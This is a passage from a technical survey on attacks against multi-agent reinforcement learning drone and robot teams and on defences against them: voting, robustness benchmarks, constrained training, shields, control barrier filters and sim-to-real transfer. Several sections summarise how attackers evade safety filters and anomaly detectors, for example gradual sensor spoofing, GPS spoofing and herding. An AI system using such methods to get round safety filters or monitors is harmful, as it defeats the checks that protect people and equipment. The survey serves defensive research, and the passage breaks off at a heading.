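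The certificates do not guarantee the robots' success under attack, which is an experimental result. They cover only an agent that votes over noisy copies of its observation, and Ahmed's robots do not vote because voting lowered their success rate without attacks to about 65%. The certified radius is small compared with the attacks. Each observation has 75 entries, so an attack that moves all of them by 0.2 has a Euclidean size of 1.73, about twelve times the average radius. A certificate also shows only that small changes to the observation will not change the action, so a bad action can be certified too.

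### Outvoting false messages

A receiver can defend against false messages by comparing all the messages it gets. Suppose five drones report their distance to the same target as 100, 102, 101, 99 and 500 metres, after correcting for their own positions. The mean is 902 / 5 = 180.4 metres, so the one false report moves the estimate by about 80 metres, and a larger false value would move it further. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 101 metres, and it would still be 101 if the false report were 5,000.

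The median also provides a certificate, because it always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports if fewer than half the reports are false. With five reports, the receiver can tolerate two false ones. If the drones that sent 99 and 500 both report 500, the median is 102, but if a third drone also reports 500, the median becomes 500.

Majority voting extends the idea to messages that are not numbers. The receiver can run its policy many times, each time on a different small subset of the messages, and take the most common action. For example, five messages form ten pairs. If one message is false, six pairs exclude it, and if those six all lead to the same action, the false message cannot change the result. With two false messages, only three of the ten pairs exclude both, which is too few to guarantee the result. Using single messages instead of pairs restores the guarantee, since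 three of the five are true, but the policy then has less information each time it chooses an action.

These guarantees no longer hold once half the reports are false, which can happen even if the enemy captures no more drones. An enemy could jam one honest sender, leaving two honest reports against two false ones. A single captured drone could also send reports under several names if the team does not check identities. Spoofed GPS can make many honest drones wrong at once, and the median then falls among their wrong reports.

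Voting can also discard correct reports. Four drones that cannot see an intruder may outvote the one that can. Taking the median works for repeated measurements of one quantity, such as the distance to a shared target, but much less well for rare sightings.

Filtering messages also does not stop a hostile agent from doing harm through its movements. The study of hidden Byzantine agents notes that, in physical teams, a vehicle that blocks a route or abandons its gate does harm even if every receiver ignores its messages.

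### What 82,620 experiments found

Researchers usually test a new defence in a few games, against the attack it was built for. The study of 82,620 experiments by Li and colleagues gives a broader basis for judging such results. It measures two properties of a fixed policy π:

- **Robustness** is the average total reward while a disturbance u acts throughout the episode.
- **Resilience** is the average total reward when the episode starts from the state in which a disturbance left the team, with no disturbance after that.

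Some teams recovered well from strange positions but failed while noise continued, and others did the opposite.

The researchers used 18 tasks: six with robotic hands, six with quadrotor swarms, three with traffic lights and three with power grids. They trained teams with MAPPO and two related algorithms, HAPPO and MADDPG, and changed one of 15 training settings at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version five times on each task and tested each result 27 times: once without a disturbance and twice with each of 13 disturbances. This made 82,620 tests in total (5 × 27 × 18 × 34). The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors, or 26 years on a single one.

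| What the disturbance changes | Versions | Agents affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; a white-box attack that does the most harm at each step; an attack learned by reinforcement learning | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions; the worst action at each step; a learned hostile policy | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 | 6 |
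| Environment | Changed physical properties such as mass or speed, counting the worst of 50 runs | The whole task | 1 |

Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best were usually also the most robust and resilient. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage, so a high score in normal conditions is weak evidence that a team will withstand a severe attack. No algorithm was best overall. MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations, while MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, perhaps because it adds random noise to its own actions throughout training.

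Robustness to one type of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another. Teams that did well under one observation attack tended to do well under others, but those results were much less useful for predicting how they would handle disturbed actions or a changed environment. Li and colleagues point out that the Bayesian-game defence, which prepares agents for hostile actions, remains vulnerable to disturbed observations. The 2023 paper on that defence reports that it beat its rivals under observation attacks, and both can be true if the rivals did even worse.

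Robustness to attacks on the whole group also did not reliably carry over to attacks on one agent. M3DDPG, an older defence, trains against small disturbances to every agent but fails when a single agent is heavily disturbed. A team of drones that passes a test with a little noise added to every drone therefore still needs to be tested with one drone captured.

These findings come from comparing teams that mostly had no robust training, so they do not rule out that training against one attack can help with another. In Lee and colleagues' results, it sometimes helped and sometimes did not. The 13 disturbances are also milder than a real capture. At strength 0.2, the hostile policy controls one agent's actions only a fifth of the time, while an adversary who has captured a drone controls all of them.

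### How much tuning alone can do

The study's most practical result is that ordinary training settings matter a great deal. In 9 of the 18 tasks, they had more influence than the choice of algorithm. These changes helped most often:

- Save the version of the team that does best on cooperation, robustness and resilience together, instead of the last version. Robustness keeps changing after the normal score has levelled off.
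- Let the critic learn faster than the actor.
- Use Leaky ReLU, a network component that passes on a weak signal where the standard ReLU passes none.
- Leave out two common techniques, GAE and PopArt. The first blends reward estimates over several steps, and the second rescales the critic's targets.
- Share one network only among agents of the same kind.
- Encourage more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO.

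Using the best settings for each task improved cooperation by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%, without any adversarial training. The researchers also applied the settings to ERNIE, a defence that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly. ERNIE's robustness rose by 65.8% and its resilience by 83.0%.

The first set of figures probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three measures they reported. The ERNIE result is better evidence, since the settings came from other methods. Either way, when a new defence beats a poorly tuned one by a third, the difference may be due to tuning. Tuning is much less likely to explain the result for the interaction-breaking method, which raised the win rate on the eight-Marine map from 13.5% under WALL to 88.4%.

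Few studies of these defences measure resilience separately. A Wolfpack attack stops after a set number of steps, so a team's win rate reflects both its resistance during the attack and its recovery afterwards. A commander might need to know whether a team lacks resistance or recovery, because one that resists poorly but recovers well could withdraw and return.

### Attackers that adapt

An enemy that learns of a defence will look for a way around it, as researchers did with each defence of KataGo. The strongest test is therefore to freeze the defended team and train a new attacker against it. Most of these defences have not passed this test.

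| Defence | What its attacker may do | Test against an attacker that adapts to the finished team |
|---|---|---|
| WALL | Override the actions of one agent, then its helpers | Not by an unrestricted attacker; a different attack cut wins to 13.5% on one map |
| Interaction-breaking training | Hide two groups from each other and override some actions | No; known kinds of attack with new random seeds |
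| Bayesian game | Control one agent for a whole episode | Yes, through that agent's actions |
| Hidden Byzantine learning | Replace the actions of a fixed, unknown group | Proof covers every replacement, apart from the response gap; no experiment |
| Robust separation of drones | Shift reported positions by up to 60 metres at random steps | None reported |
| Attacked observations with radius term | Change every robot's observation within a budget | Partly; calculated from the finished network, one step at a time |

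Ahmed's test is better than most because the attacks use the defended network's own weights, but it probably misses the worst case. At a budget of 0.2, the simplest attack, a single calculation, cut the unprotected team's success to 2.5%. An attack that searched in ten smaller steps left it at 72.5%, even when Ahmed counted the worst of five attempts. Both attacks are designed to change each robot's next action, without selecting for changes that would jam the whole team. An attacker that first learns which mistakes hurt the team, as Lin and colleagues' did in 2020, might do more harm to the defended team too.

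Developers could already test these defences more strictly with existing attacks. They could run AMI against one agent of a team trained with the interaction-breaking method, and Lin and colleagues' attack against the observations of a team trained with the Bayesian method. Each test would give the attacker a route that the defence was not designed to block, and as much practice as the developers can provide.

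## Can fixed safety limits be enforced around a learned team?

Training against attacks makes failures rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy won't fly a drone into its neighbour. Developers can set an explicit limit, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, and train the team to respect it. They can also add a safety filter, a separate component between the policy and the motors that overrides any action that would break the limit. A filter can guarantee the minimum distance between two vehicles if it has correct positions and the vehicles brake as hard as its designers assumed. The guarantee weakens when many vehicles are close together. In one simulated warehouse, robots with filters still broke a limit in 20% to 70% of episodes.

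### Limits learned in training

Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning gives the team a safety cost at each step as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever two drones are less than 4 metres apart, and 0 otherwise. Developers choose a bound d, and training looks for the joint policy π that solves this problem:

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the bound into a price λ for each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximize J_R − λ(J_C − d), and the algorithm regularly adjusts the price:

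λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If the bound d is 0.1, η is 0.5 and the team's average cost is 0.9, the penalty weight rises by 0.4, which discourages violations. When the cost falls below the bound, the weight falls too. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of training is often unstable in practice, partly because the penalty weights are inaccurate.

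A bound on average cost permits single violations. Suppose a team keeps its distance in 99 flights and spends ten steps too close in the hundredth. Its average cost is 0.1 per flight, which meets the bound, even if the hundredth flight ended in a collision. Setting the bound to zero would still not rule out violations, because training only estimates the cost from simulated episodes, and no component checks the policy's actions after training.

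Some methods, such as WCMASAC, use a stricter measure: they bound the average cost over only the worst share of outcomes. In the worst ten of those 100 flights, the average cost is 1, ten times the bound, so the same team would fail. This measure gives more weight to rare accidents but does not rule them out.

*AttentionSwarm* also uses learned limits, although the name of its central component, "attention control barrier function", suggests a filter. Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues (2025) replaced the Lagrange multipliers with a network that gives more weight to the most relevant obstacles. They claim a formal guarantee in their abstract, but their method uses the network's output as a penalty during training, which they call a soft constraint.

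The researchers tested the method on two Crazyflies, quadrotors small enough to fly indoors, tracked by a motion-capture system. The drones landed successfully in 87% of attempts, compared with 80% for an earlier method. In a simulated race, the success rate was 100% with one obstacle and 95% with three. These are good results for a learned policy, but the team had only two members and the researchers ran the race only 15 times.

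### Attacks on teams trained to be safe

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an attacker can make such teams break their limits without hurting their performance. The attacker has white-box access to the policies and critics, and alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents while the team is running. As in Lin and colleagues' attack on a QMIX team, the attacker first chooses harmful actions and then searches for small changes to observations that provoke them. It chooses all the compromised agents' actions together and accounts for the corrections that the other agents can make.

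The study covers three simulated benchmarks: a running robot with several agents controlling its joints, a pair of robotic hands, and vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. In the hand task, six agents must turn two objects, and the cost is 1 whenever a certain finger moves beyond its permitted range. The table shows the results when the attacker changed three agents' observations by at most 0.06 per entry.

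| Training method | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO with Lagrangian prices | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC with Lagrangian prices | 26.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

Three of the four teams broke the limit even without an attack. Under attack, every team broke it more often while its reward stayed the same or rose slightly, so an operator who watched only mission performance would not notice the additional violations. The reward can rise because a safety limit often rules out actions that would earn more.

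Random noise of the same size left the cost of the Lagrangian MAPPO team at zero, so a developer who tested that team only with noise would wrongly conclude that it stayed within its limit. The number of compromised agents generally mattered more than the size of the changes. The new attack was only slightly more harmful than an older one that simply raises the predicted cost. With three agents compromised, the older attack raised the MAPPO team's cost to 18.6.

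This attacker would be hard to deploy. It needs access to the networks and the full state, and about 0.6 seconds of computing per step, while a small drone may receive a new command every tenth of a second. But an attacker may succeed with less knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes one that infers a controller's limit from recordings of safe behaviour. Attacks guided by the inferred limit caused more violations than attacks guided by a scrambled version of it. Each controller ran a single simulated car or drone, so the result may not carry over to teams.

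Developers can include such attacks in training. *TCRL* (2026) reports that this cut the safety cost under attack by a factor of up to 190, also for single agents. But the cost is an average, so even a large reduction does not guarantee that any particular flight will be safe.

### Shields

A shield is a filter built from a formal rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states. Suppose the airspace is a grid of 100 cells and the rule forbids two drones from sharing a cell. Before the mission, the developers calculate every state from which the drones can keep obeying the rule forever. During the mission, the shield replaces any action that would take the drones out of this set and leaves the policy's other actions unchanged. The shield must look ahead because a fast drone may be unable to stop before the next cell.

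The calculation grows quickly with the number of drones. Two drones can occupy the 100 cells in 10,000 ways, but ten can occupy them in 10²⁰ ways. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If wind can push a drone two cells in one step and the model allows for only one, the shield may approve an action that leads to a collision.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function h of the vehicles' state that is positive when they are safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires

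dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may fall quickly when the margin is large but must fall more slowly as the limit gets closer. The rate constant α sets how quickly. If the policy's action u* satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest action that does:

minimize ‖u − u*‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose two drones are 10 metres apart and must stay at least 4 metres apart. The margin h is 6 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 × 6 = 3 m/s, so the drones may close no faster than that. If their policies command a closing speed of 8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 3 m/s. The speed limit drops to 1 m/s when they are 6 metres apart and to zero at 4 metres. Even if they always close at the highest permitted speed, they approach the 4-metre minimum ever more slowly and never cross it.

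The filter does not use information about how the policy works or why it chose a dangerous action. It can therefore block a collision caused by poor training, a backdoor or an opponent's unusual movements. But it is only as reliable as its input data. If a spoofed position makes the drones appear to be 14 metres apart, the filter calculates a margin of 10 metres and allows a closing speed of 5 m/s. If the error stays at 4 metres and the drones keep closing as fast as permitted, they cross the true limit after 1.8 seconds. The filter stops them only when they appear to be 4 metres apart, when the true distance between them is zero.

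*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) describes an attacker who can produce such an error gradually. A vehicle's software normally predicts each sensor reading and raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. The attacker keeps every false reading close enough to the prediction to avoid the alarm but always shifts it in the direction that makes the vehicle appear safer, so the errors build up. The attacker must be able to replace the readings and must know how the software estimates the vehicle's position. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) presents a version of the attack that learns what it needs from data.

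Arnström and Teixeira also propose countering the attack with a detector that raises an alarm if sensor errors keep making the vehicle appear safer, since ordinary errors point in all directions. They demonstrated the attack on one simple simulated system. Training a policy to cope with false positions, as Zongo and colleagues did, might make it fly more cautiously, but would not correct the distance that the filter uses.

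### Braking and timing

The example also assumes that drones can change speed at once. Real vehicles need room to brake, so filters often limit the closing speed to

√(2A × margin)

where A is how hard the two vehicles can brake together. With A = 2 m/s² and a margin of 6 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s. If a heavy load has cut their real braking to 1 m/s², they need 12 metres to stop from that speed and have only 6.

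In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake by giving a heavy simulated drone the braking figure of a lighter one. When a person walked straight at it, the drone broke its 1-metre limit in 48% of encounters at the filter's most permissive setting, but it never did so with the correct figure.

Filters also recalculate only at intervals. Two drones closing at 3 m/s get 30 centimetres closer between updates a tenth of a second apart, so the developer has to add at least that much to the minimum distance or prove that the error between updates stays small. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) develops guarantees for multi-agent filters that update at intervals when adversaries are present.

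### From one pair to a whole team

The usual way to protect a team is to set a safety limit for each pair of vehicles. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 32 form 496, but each drone needs to consider only its neighbours. The two vehicles in a pair share any correction needed to stay within their limit. In Wu and colleagues' filter, a robot that can brake twice as hard as its neighbour makes two thirds of the correction. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) describes an early filter for vehicles with different abilities.

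Sharing the correction relies on both vehicles having a working filter. In the 10-metre example, each drone may approach the other at 1.5 m/s. If an adversary has captured one and flies it toward the other at 5 m/s, the pair closes at 6.5 m/s instead of 3. The other drone would have to retreat at 2 m/s to restore the 3 m/s limit. Wu and colleagues' filter treats people as uncooperative and makes the robot responsible for the whole correction, but a team that treated every teammate this way would need much more space.

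Safety limits that work for every pair of vehicles can still fail for three. Suppose three drones in a narrow corridor must stay 4 metres apart, and each can brake at 1 m/s². The middle drone hovers while the outer two approach it from opposite sides at 3 m/s, each from 8 metres away. Every pair is within its speed limit, but each outer drone needs 4.5 metres to stop and has only 4. The middle drone can make room for one only by moving towards the other, so at least one pair will end up less than 4 metres apart. The pairwise limits fail because they count the middle drone's braking twice, once for each pair. Wu and colleagues prove that such situations also exist for robots that can move sideways, and that reducing the assumed braking by any fixed factor does not remove them in large enough teams.

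In their simulated warehouse, teams of eight or 32 robots with different roles shared the floor with people who ignored them. Without the filter, the robots broke a limit in every episode. With it, teams of eight did so in 20% to 40% of episodes and teams of 32 in 70%. Each violation began after a conflict between limits. The median deepest intrusion was only 10% to 17% of the required distance, and in more than half of the cases the robot was not moving towards the person or object when the violation began. When a MAPPO policy trained with the filter replaced a simple hand-written controller, the share of episodes with a violation fell to between 11% and 65%, with the smallest improvement in the largest team.

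### Graph-based and layered filters

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to calculate one barrier value from all of a drone's neighbours, instead of one value per pair. Its input is a graph of nearby vehicles and obstacles, so it can handle any number of them. After training with eight agents, the network kept the safety rate above 80% in tests with more than 1,000. Six real Crazyflie drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, although a laptop did the main calculations and an external system measured the drones' positions.

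The researchers prove that a valid barrier function of this kind protects a team of any size. They cannot prove that their trained network is a valid barrier function, and they describe checking this as difficult or even impossible. The 80% safety rate in tests is impressive for a team more than a hundred times larger than the one in training, but it does not guarantee safety.

Choi and colleagues calculate a barrier for each pair of agents and use learning to avoid situations where these barriers conflict. Training penalises an agent for approaching others while more than one is nearby. If barriers still conflict, the filter that enforces them deals with the most dangerous neighbour first. They introduce the filter halfway through training and then gradually increase the minimum distance, because a strict filter from the start can prevent the team from exploring.

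This method was trained with four quadrotors and produced no near-collisions in simulations with eight. Drones were too close together in 8.8% of recorded moments with an ordinary barrier filter, and in 9.1% with a method that learns its own barrier. A few near-collisions remained among simulated air taxis, which are harder to protect because they turn slowly and cannot hover. Learning and filtering therefore work better together than either does alone, but a crowded team of fixed-wing aircraft would need more than this filter.

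### When nobody can move

A filter can prevent a collision and still cause the mission to fail. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, and each has its goal behind the other. The filter forbids them from moving closer once they are 4 metres apart. They could pass each other by moving sideways, but the filter chooses the permitted action closest to "fly forward", which is to stop. The drones are then in a deadlock, and hover until their batteries run low.

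Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, proved that deadlocks lie at the edge of the safe region, where each robot's push towards its goal exactly balances the filter's push away from the others. They wrote an algorithm that gets robots out of a deadlock and tested it on real wheeled robots. This analysis becomes almost exponentially harder as robots are added. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) extends the analysis to the starting positions and goals that inevitably lead to deadlock.

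The problem also appears in learned systems. When Zhang and colleagues packed more agents into the same space, fewer reached their goals, probably because of deadlocks. A rival reinforcement-learning method reached nearly all its goals but was much less safe. In Choi and colleagues' test with three real Crazyflie drones, a team trained without the filter took 25.29 seconds to finish a course with the filter on, because one drone missed a waypoint and had to go round again. A team trained with the filter took 12.95 seconds.

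Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prevent deadlock by specifying how much each robot yields to the others. They derive conditions under which the robots cannot get stuck, and the method also worked in simulations where some robots failed. The risk of deadlock is therefore a reason to choose a filter carefully and train with it, rather than to do without one. A deployed team must be able to break a deadlock itself, although a safety pilot may be able to do so during a flight test.

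### Can an opponent steer a team through its filter?

A drone that always keeps its distance will also back away from an enemy. An intruder could fly straight at the defender of the north gate and force it to leave the gate open. The intruder would only need to know the rule, not practice for millions of episodes to discover this weakness.

In Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020), *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, a hostile swarm captured 6% to 23% of a perimeter by exploiting the movement rules of the simulated swarm guarding it. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a less visible attack. The attacker spoofs one drone's position so that it leaves its path without hitting anything, and the other drones' responses lead to a collision elsewhere in the swarm. Investigators may then blame the wrong drone. Both attacks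 exploit swarm coordination rules, so they are only indirect evidence about a learned team with a separate filter.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, attacked safety filters directly, but on single humanoid robots. They gave a robot an extra errand, such as fetching something on its way to another task. Both tasks were legitimate, but the errand took the robot to a position from which it could not complete the original task safely using its filter. The filters checked only the present step, so they could avoid one danger by moving the robot towards a place with no safe way out. The researchers found successful attacks on all seven filters they tested and made a real humanoid collide.

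Together, these results make herding a realistic concern, but none of the three studies measured it in a learned team with a filter. Developers could test for it by freezing both the policy and the filter and training an opponent to push the team out of position. If they tried to prevent herding by removing the minimum distance that defenders must keep from enemy drones, the enemy could ram the defenders.

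### What a limit can express

A barrier function needs a number that the vehicle can measure and that its actions change in a known way. Many physical limits fit this description:

| Limit | Number that must not fall below zero |
|---|---|
| Separation | Distance to the neighbour, minus the minimum distance |
| Geofence | Distance to the edge of the permitted area, counted as negative outside it |
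| Time limit | Time left, minus the time needed to fly home |

With the time limit, for example, a drone that is 3 kilometres from home and flies at 20 m/s must turn back when it has 150 seconds left. Strong headwinds would lengthen the flight home, so the developer needs a margin here too.

Limits can also depend on what a robot is, what it carries and what is near it. In Wu and colleagues' warehouse, flying robots had to stay 1 metre from people, and robots with hazardous loads had to keep the load 2 metres away. The filter derived these limits from a list of classes and rules, so it could apply them to new types of robot. A fixed table written for the original robots failed in 89% to 100% of episodes when new types of robot or load appeared. But the method relies on correct labels, so if the software labels a person as a crate, the filter applies only the limits for a crate.

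That dependence is much more serious for a rule such as "never attack a civilian". A filter can block fire at anything labelled civilian, but no sensor measures whether someone is a combatant. That may depend on what the person is doing, whether they are trying to surrender, and facts that no camera can record. The filter would then guarantee only that the system doesn't fire at anything labelled civilian, and most of the risk would come from wrong labels.

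Proportionality is even harder to express as a fixed limit. It requires weighing expected harm to civilians against the military advantage a commander anticipates, and the two have no common unit. A developer could invent a score for each, but the filter would then enforce those scores even if they were wrong. Developers could also set cruder limits, such as a minimum distance from every hospital on a map or a maximum number of shots. These can prevent some unlawful strikes, but a strike that satisfies all of them may still be disproportionate.

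## What changes when a team moves from the simulator to real vehicles?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a team behaves in the training simulator and on physical vehicles. A safety filter works only if its designers know how the vehicles brake and where they are, and a policy trained in a simulator depends on the same kind of knowledge. Indoors, teams of up to eight quadrotors have flown with policies trained only in simulation. On open water, teams with learned policies have scored far lower than teams with hand-written ones. In the best-documented military transfer, the X-62A, a learned policy flew a single aircraft rather than a team. None of these tests ran long enough to show that failures are rare.

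### Where the gap comes from

Small errors matter more in a team because every member has to cope with them. If each of eight drones does its part correctly in 99% of missions, and their failures are independent, all eight succeed together in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of missions. Real failures also spread. A drone that arrives late changes what its teammates observe and may put them in a situation that never came up in training.

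| Difference from the simulator | Possible effect on a team |
|---|---|
| Downwash, the air that rotors push downwards | A drone that passes under a teammate loses height, so a tight formation can fail although each drone flies well alone |
| Sensor noise | Two drones place one intruder in different spots, and neither covers the gap between them |
| Delay | Each drone reacts to where its teammates were; at 4 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds is an error of 40 cm |
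| Lost packets | A defender that misses the message "north is covered" goes north too |
| Unequal vehicles | A drone with weak motors arrives after its teammates have committed to a plan |
| Unfamiliar opponents | The team divides its work to suit the opponents it trained against, and a different opponent finds a place unguarded |

Developers can simulate the first five differences if they know their rough size, but they can simulate an opponent only if they have thought of its tactics themselves or trained the simulated opponent to find some.

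### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many slightly different simulators, in the hope that the real vehicles will resemble one of them. Developers proceed as follows:

1. List the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as mass, motor delay and sensor noise.
2. Choose a range for each property.
3. At the start of each episode, draw new values from these ranges, separately for each vehicle if the real ones differ.
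4. Train the policy π to do well on average:

maximize the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from D

Here ξ is one set of drawn values, D describes the ranges, and J is the expected reward. *Sim2Sea* (2026) used a targeted version of this method and reports that the resulting policy steered a 17-ton uncrewed vessel through congested open water without further training on the vessel. The test involved only one vessel, so the policy did not have to coordinate with teammates.

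Randomisation does not prepare drones for a physical property that nobody chose to vary. For example, training with random changes to a drone's mass does not teach it to handle the airflow underneath another drone. *QuadSwarm* (2023), which describes a simulator for drone teams, relies on randomisation to make up for effects that its physics omits, and leaves more accurate aerodynamics to future work.

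Averaging can also hide rare failures. A policy that earns a reward of 1 in 98% of the simulated variations but crashes and earns 0 in the other 2% averages 0.98. Training that maximizes average reward would therefore lead to this policy rather than a cautious one that earns 0.95 in every variation.

### System identification

System identification replaces guesses about the vehicle with measurements:

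1. Give a real vehicle a series of known commands and record how it moves.
2. Run the same commands in the simulator.
3. Adjust the simulator's parameters θ until the two paths agree as closely as possible:

minimize Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, θ)‖² over the recorded times t

4. Check the result on flights that played no part in the adjustment.

Many simulators model a drone as closing 63% of the difference between its actual and commanded tilt in a fixed time. If that time is 0.1 seconds in the simulator, a drone told to tilt by 20° reaches 12.6° after 0.1 seconds. If the real drone takes 0.2 seconds to close the same 63%, it reaches only 7.9° in the same 0.1 seconds, so it begins to turn later than it did in the simulator where its policy and its teammates' policies were trained.

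Measurements of a drone describe one vehicle on one day. Its battery will run down, its motors will wear, and the next drone from the factory will differ slightly. Measuring drones one at a time also can't reveal downwash between them. Developers therefore often measure typical values first and then randomise around them.

### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, developers connect real equipment to a simulated world before they risk a full flight:

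1. Load the finished software onto the vehicle's own computer.
2. Feed that computer simulated sensor readings in real time.
3. Return its commands to the simulator, which calculates the next readings.
4. Add delays, lost messages and faults, and check how the team responds.

Testing a policy on the vehicle's own computer before field trials can reveal calculations that take too long or commands in the wrong units. A cheaper test runs the vehicle's software on an ordinary computer. In *Pyquaticus*, Crowley, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between their policies and their boats' control software this way, and could then start their river experiments without the usual long search for communication faults.

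Developers can also fly a real vehicle against a simulated one. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real drone that caught a simulated evader seven times in 28 seconds without crashing or leaving its indoor arena. This set-up protects the equipment, but a simulated evader cannot disturb the air or hit the pursuer, so the test leaves those parts of the gap between simulation and reality unexamined.

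### Drone teams indoors

Much of the research is still done only in simulation. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports high capture rates for several pursuers, but warns that sensor noise, unmodelled dynamics and disturbances may change the results on real drones.

The largest drone team to move from the simulator to real flight in these experiments had eight members. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train quadrotors to set their own motor thrust and respond to their nearest neighbours. Each drone earned its own reward for reaching its place and avoiding collisions, so the drones were less closely tied as a team than agents in a Dec-POMDP, which share one reward. The simulator included motor and sensor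 noise, with settings estimated from real drones. When two simulated drones collided, the simulator pushed and spun them at random because real collisions are too complicated to model in detail.

Two groups of four real Crazyflie drones swapped places by flying through each other. The simulator did not model downwash, but the drones recovered from it, and even from some light collisions. They reached 4 m/s, compared with 1 m/s for a conventional planner on the same task.

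In simulation, teams of eight had almost no collisions. With 128 drones, each drone had a collision about every seven seconds, or every 44 seconds after extra training at that size. The real drones used a simpler network with only about 1,000 weights, because the Crazyflie's processor is small, so these collision rates do not apply to them. The flight evidence is mainly paths, speeds and videos, which show that the transfer is possible but give no failure rate.

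A policy can also be too aggressive for real machines. In Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, three drones learned with MAPPO to catch a faster evader among obstacles. The researchers calibrated the simulator using system identification, but a policy that caught the evader in all four simulated layouts made the real drones crash in all four. When the researchers rewarded smooth control from the start, the drones learned to stay where they were, so the researchers trained them to catch the evader first and added the smoothness reward later.

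That final policy caught the evader in 98.7% to 100% of simulated episodes, depending on the layout. On real Crazyflie drones, with five flights per layout, it took between 8% fewer and 24% more steps than the aggressive policy had taken in simulation. This is good evidence that the pursuit tactics also work on real drones. But the evader was virtual, and the drones received its exact position whenever one of them had a clear line of sight. A computer on the ground ran the networks and sent commands by radio.

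Llanes, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied the evaders' side of a chase in *Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, accepted at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Two evaders learned with MAPPO to lure two pursuers into colliding with each other before flying to a goal. In simulation, 94% to 96.5% of the evaders reached the goal, depending on how the pursuers steered. Evaders trained only in one-on-one chases succeeded 9.5% to 23% of the time, so most of the success came from cooperation. With four evaders and four pursuers, the cooperative evaders' success rate fell to between 54% and 86%.

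Llanes and colleagues made the game easier for the flight test. The Crazyflies could not fly faster than 1 m/s, so the researchers tightened the limits on tilt and thrust and retrained the team. They also counted two pursuers as colliding when they came within 50 cm of each other, up from 20 cm in simulation, and let the evaders arrive at up to 0.6 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. The evaders could now tilt further than the pursuers, although the original game gave the pursuers the stronger controls. The researchers present one flight, in which the lure worked and the evaders reached the goal. They name radio delay and limited bandwidth as the largest differences from the simulator. To avoid downwash, they kept the drones' hovering positions apart.

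All three projects used motion-capture cameras to track the real drones. Outdoors, a team would have to rely on satellite positioning, cameras or radar, so these flights leave most of the sensing problem untested.

### An unequal team

A follow-up by Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a more detailed simulator and gave each agent a second layer of control. The agent's network sets short-term targets, and an optimiser uses a physical model of the vehicle to calculate commands that the vehicle can carry out.

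The researchers compared this combined design with ordinary networks in another two-against-two chase. During training, they randomised the drones' mass around 40.6 grams, with a spread of at most 2 grams. In simulated tests, they varied each evader's mass separately by up to 10 grams either way, without giving the optimiser the new values. The combined design did better across the whole range, but it took 162 hours to train, compared with 27 hours for the best ordinary network.

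In a second task, a drone had to land on a moving rover, and each vehicle had its own policy. The ordinary networks learned this faster in simulation. On the real vehicles, the combined design landed in all five attempts, while the ordinary networks landed three times and missed by about half a metre twice. Learning speed in simulation was therefore a poor guide to performance on the real vehicles, though ten attempts are not many. If the two designs were equally reliable and eight of the ten attempts succeeded, the combined design would still have a 22% chance of landing all five times.

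### Capture the flag on water

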